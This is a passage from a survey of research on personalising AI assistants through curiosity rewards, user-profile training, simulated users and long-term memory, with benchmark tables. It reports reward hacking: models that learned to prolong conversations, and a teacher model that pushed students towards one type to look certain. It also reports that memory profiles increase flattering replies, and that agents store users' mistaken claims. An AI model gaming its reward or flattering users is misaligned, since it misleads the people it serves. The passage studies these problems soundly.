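Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to ask. The reward comes only at the end of a conversation, and a reply that suits the majority usually earns it. They therefore add a bonus on each turn for learning about the user. A separate model, Gemma 7B, reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability that the user belongs to each of several types. The bonus is

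bonus = probability of the true type after the turn − probability before it

A question that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4. Another question that leaves it at 0.9 earns nothing.

Over a conversation, the bonuses add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so a model gains nothing by dragging the conversation out. When the researchers instead rewarded the accuracy of the estimate on every turn, the model learned to prolong its conversations. A bonus for improvement, suitably discounted over time, makes the best strategy easier to find and, by an existing theorem, doesn't change which strategy is best.

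Wan and colleagues trained a model to teach simulated students who each preferred one of two learning styles. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared its conversations with those of a model trained in the same way but without the bonus. The model with the bonus won 75% of the comparisons on personalisation but only 40% on overall conversation quality. A version that used the logarithm of the probability won 74% on personalisation and 57.5% on overall quality.

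Another version rewarded the teacher for being certain about the student's type, whether or not the estimate was right. The teacher tended to insist on hands-on activities even when a student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues think it was trying to make every student look like the same type. A real assistant with such a reward might likewise push users towards whatever made them easy to classify.

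Two learning styles are far simpler than real preferences, and one direct question can reveal which a student prefers. The researchers also designed a harder task, recommending exercise to people described by 20 facts, five of which mattered. Their only reported result on this task is that a scripted program succeeded 88% of the time, which shows that the task can be solved but not that the bonus helps.

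### Rewards for the profile and the reply

*Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLPA, a method that trains a model to write down what it has learned about a user. Qwen 2.5 3B is trained in conversation with GPT-4o-mini, which plays a user and gradually reveals a hidden profile. On each turn, Qwen writes its current version of the profile along with its reply, and receives one reward for the profile and another for the reply.

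The profile reward is twice the number of correct entries, divided by the number of entries Qwen wrote plus the number in the true profile. If the true profile has ten entries and Qwen writes six, four of them correct, the reward is 8/16, or 0.5. Adding wild guesses would lower the reward. For the second reward, GPT-4o-mini checks whether the reply fits the profile Qwen has written. A reply that fails any of five basic requirements, such as relevance, scores zero.

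The table shows how well the replies suited simulated users, out of 100. In the second column, the profiles included kinds of information absent from training.

| Model | Familiar kinds of profile | New kinds of profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, untrained | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on example replies | 44.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen, preference optimisation | 45.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen, RLPA | 73.4 | 52.7 |
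| GPT-4o, prompted to criticise its own replies | 74.6 | 54.7 |

RLPA scored slightly below GPT-4o on these scores, although the abstract reports that it surpassed GPT-4o. Its replies improved faster than GPT-4o's over a conversation. With familiar profiles, the model scored 45.5 when trained on the profile reward alone and 66.2 when trained on the reply reward alone, so an accurate profile had limited use until the model also learned to apply it.

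The model trained with RLPA adapted well when a user's preferences changed halfway through a conversation. It scored 70 on the turn when they changed and 82 three turns later, while the score of a model trained with preference optimisation fell from 72 to 26. Zhao and colleagues did not test the RLPA model with real users, and GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the judge during training.

### Learning from replies written with inside knowledge

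*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) uses simulated users to produce better example replies. One policy plays a user and updates a written record of that user's beliefs, goals and mood as the conversation goes on. Another, called the Oracle, reads this record before writing the assistant's replies. A student model then trains on the conversations without the record. For example, if someone asks for a revision timetable and the record shows that they are close to giving up the course, the Oracle can write a gentler plan. The student model has to learn which words in the conversation called for that plan.

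The student can learn only from clues in the conversation. If a conversation fits two states of mind equally well and the Oracle replies differently to each, the student can at best learn to give each reply half the time, like the assistant that guesses about tennis. The Oracle also rarely needs to ask about something already in its record, so its replies may not teach the student when to ask.

The training set has 3,312 dialogue examples and 4,932 questions about users, such as which reply would suit them. Human annotators checked 1,240 of the simulated conversations and found 98% coherent and consistent with the user's record. Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on PrefEval and two versions of PersonaMem, in which a model picks one of four replies after reading a user's earlier conversations. The first version, from *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), follows 20 invented people whose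 preferences change in response to events in their lives. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), users reveal their preferences only indirectly.

| Model | PrefEval, written replies (%) | PersonaMem, version 1 (%) | PersonaMem, version 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 23.4 | 49.9 | 32.0 |
| Qwen with Mem0, a searchable memory | – | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Qwen, Mind2Dialogue | 56.8 | 56.4 | 42.0 |
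| GPT-5 mini | 90.8 | 61.5 | 49.2 |

The gains on the two benchmarks came largely from different parts of the training data. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the dialogues alone raised its PrefEval score from 24.5% to 66.0%, but its score on PersonaMem's second version stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Training on the questions alone raised the PersonaMem score to 38.6% and slightly lowered the PrefEval score. Practice with multiple-choice questions therefore explains most of the improvement on PersonaMem.

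The training also improved Qwen's and Llama's reasoning about what characters in stories believe. A third model, OLMo 3 7B, improved at personalisation but lost 8 points on one of the belief tests. As with the curiosity reward and RLPA, no real users tried the trained assistants. Among these studies of asking and inferring, only the 2023 interviews measured success against real people's answers.

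### Memory across conversations

An assistant that remembers an answer doesn't have to ask again. Developers can put a user's whole history in the prompt, keep a running summary, store separate facts and retrieve those that seem relevant, or let the model search the files. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on the simulated histories of 200 users across social media, chatbots and a calendar.

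The histories are based on more than a million likes, skips and other real actions on social media. Each user in that dataset combines the actions of about ten similar people, to protect privacy. GPT-5.5 then wrote the personas, posts and conversations, so the users are more realistic than purely invented ones but are not real individuals.

The table shows four ways of giving GPT-5.5 the history. Scores are out of 100, and a token is a word or part of a word.

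| Form of memory | All tasks | Preferences that changed | Finding a half-remembered post | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 53.4 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 417,000 |
| Running summary | 49.4 | 79.7 | 6.2 | 5,300 |
| Retrieved facts (Mem0) | 48.8 | 56.9 | 25.7 | 3,600 |
| Searching the files | 53.2 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 132,000 |

Memories go out of date when, for example, someone loses interest in a hobby, finishes the trip they were planning, or moves to another city without mentioning it. The running summary handled changed preferences best, probably because each update can replace an old preference with the new one. A system that retrieves separate facts may find the old preference and miss the later one. But a summary also drops details, which is why it failed so badly at finding a particular post.

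The best overall score was 53.7, from Claude Opus 4.8 searching the files. Stronger models have come out since. No model scored above 12.5 on warning users who were about to make a mistake, such as asking about a train to Newark when their calendar showed a flight from New York's JFK airport.

Some tasks test whether the model avoids bringing up sensitive information that is irrelevant to the request. For example, it shouldn't mention the user's interest in facial surgery when asked for a hotel. On questions where the history contained a sensitive event, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 38 when given the whole history and 60 when given a summary, while GPT-5.5 scored about 64 and 63. Another task tests whether the model makes up a personal fact that it needs but the user has never shared. With the whole history, GPT-5.5 scored 89 on this task and Gemini scored 47.

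*DynamicMem* (2026) follows simulated users for 15 months, or about 2.2 million tokens each, and tests five memory systems along the way. As the history grew, the systems became steadily less accurate about the user's current state, but their personalised service did not decline in the same way. A developer who checked only the quality of the service could therefore miss that the system's record of the user was becoming less accurate.

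### Whether memory makes assistants more flattering

A memory can also influence an answer that should be the same for everyone. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 38 American students, who used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks and sent it 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". A reply counted as flattering if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

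Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations in the prompt, and with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Flattering replies without context (%) | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
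| GPT-5.1 | 41 | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have affected flattery more than the facts in them did. Conversations with no information about the student also increased flattery in some models, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout. In the two models that Jain and colleagues checked, flattery was not significantly related to how accurately the model had inferred a student's personality. GPT-4o judged the replies, and its judgments matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

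The results for political slant were different. Students rated how closely explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views, without being told which explanations had drawn on their conversations. On average, the conversations made no significant difference to these ratings, but the better a model had inferred a student's politics, the higher the student rated the match. Compared with no inference, a very accurate one was associated with ratings about 0.4 points higher on a four-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.25 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini.

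GPT-5.1's result suggests that memory doesn't have to make an assistant more flattering. But the researchers had to build the memory profiles themselves, so the commercial systems of the time may have behaved differently.

Later benchmarks test this problem more directly. *PersistBench* (2026) checks whether a user's stored beliefs change the assistant's answers to questions where those beliefs shouldn't matter. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can tell when to use a memory, limit its influence, update it or ignore it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) looks at assistants that write to their own memory. If such an assistant agrees with a user's mistaken claim and saves it, it can treat the claim as established fact in later conversations.

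### Control of the record

Jain and colleagues suggest showing users their memory profile, marking which details influenced each reply, and letting users turn personalisation down. An assistant could also write a second reply without the memory and compare the two, which would show whether its verdict changes only because of who is asking. Jain and colleagues did not test any of these remedies, though participants in Chen and colleagues' dashboard study wanted similar control.

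Telling an assistant to leave something out doesn't always work. PersonaMem-v3 tested whether models respect such requests and avoid personal details that would be awkward to mention. Scores ranged from 60 for Gemini 3.5 Flash with the whole history to 83 for Claude Opus 4.8. Deleting the information is safer than asking the model to ignore it, as long as it is also deleted from the original conversation and every summary made from it. Otherwise the assistant could infer it again.
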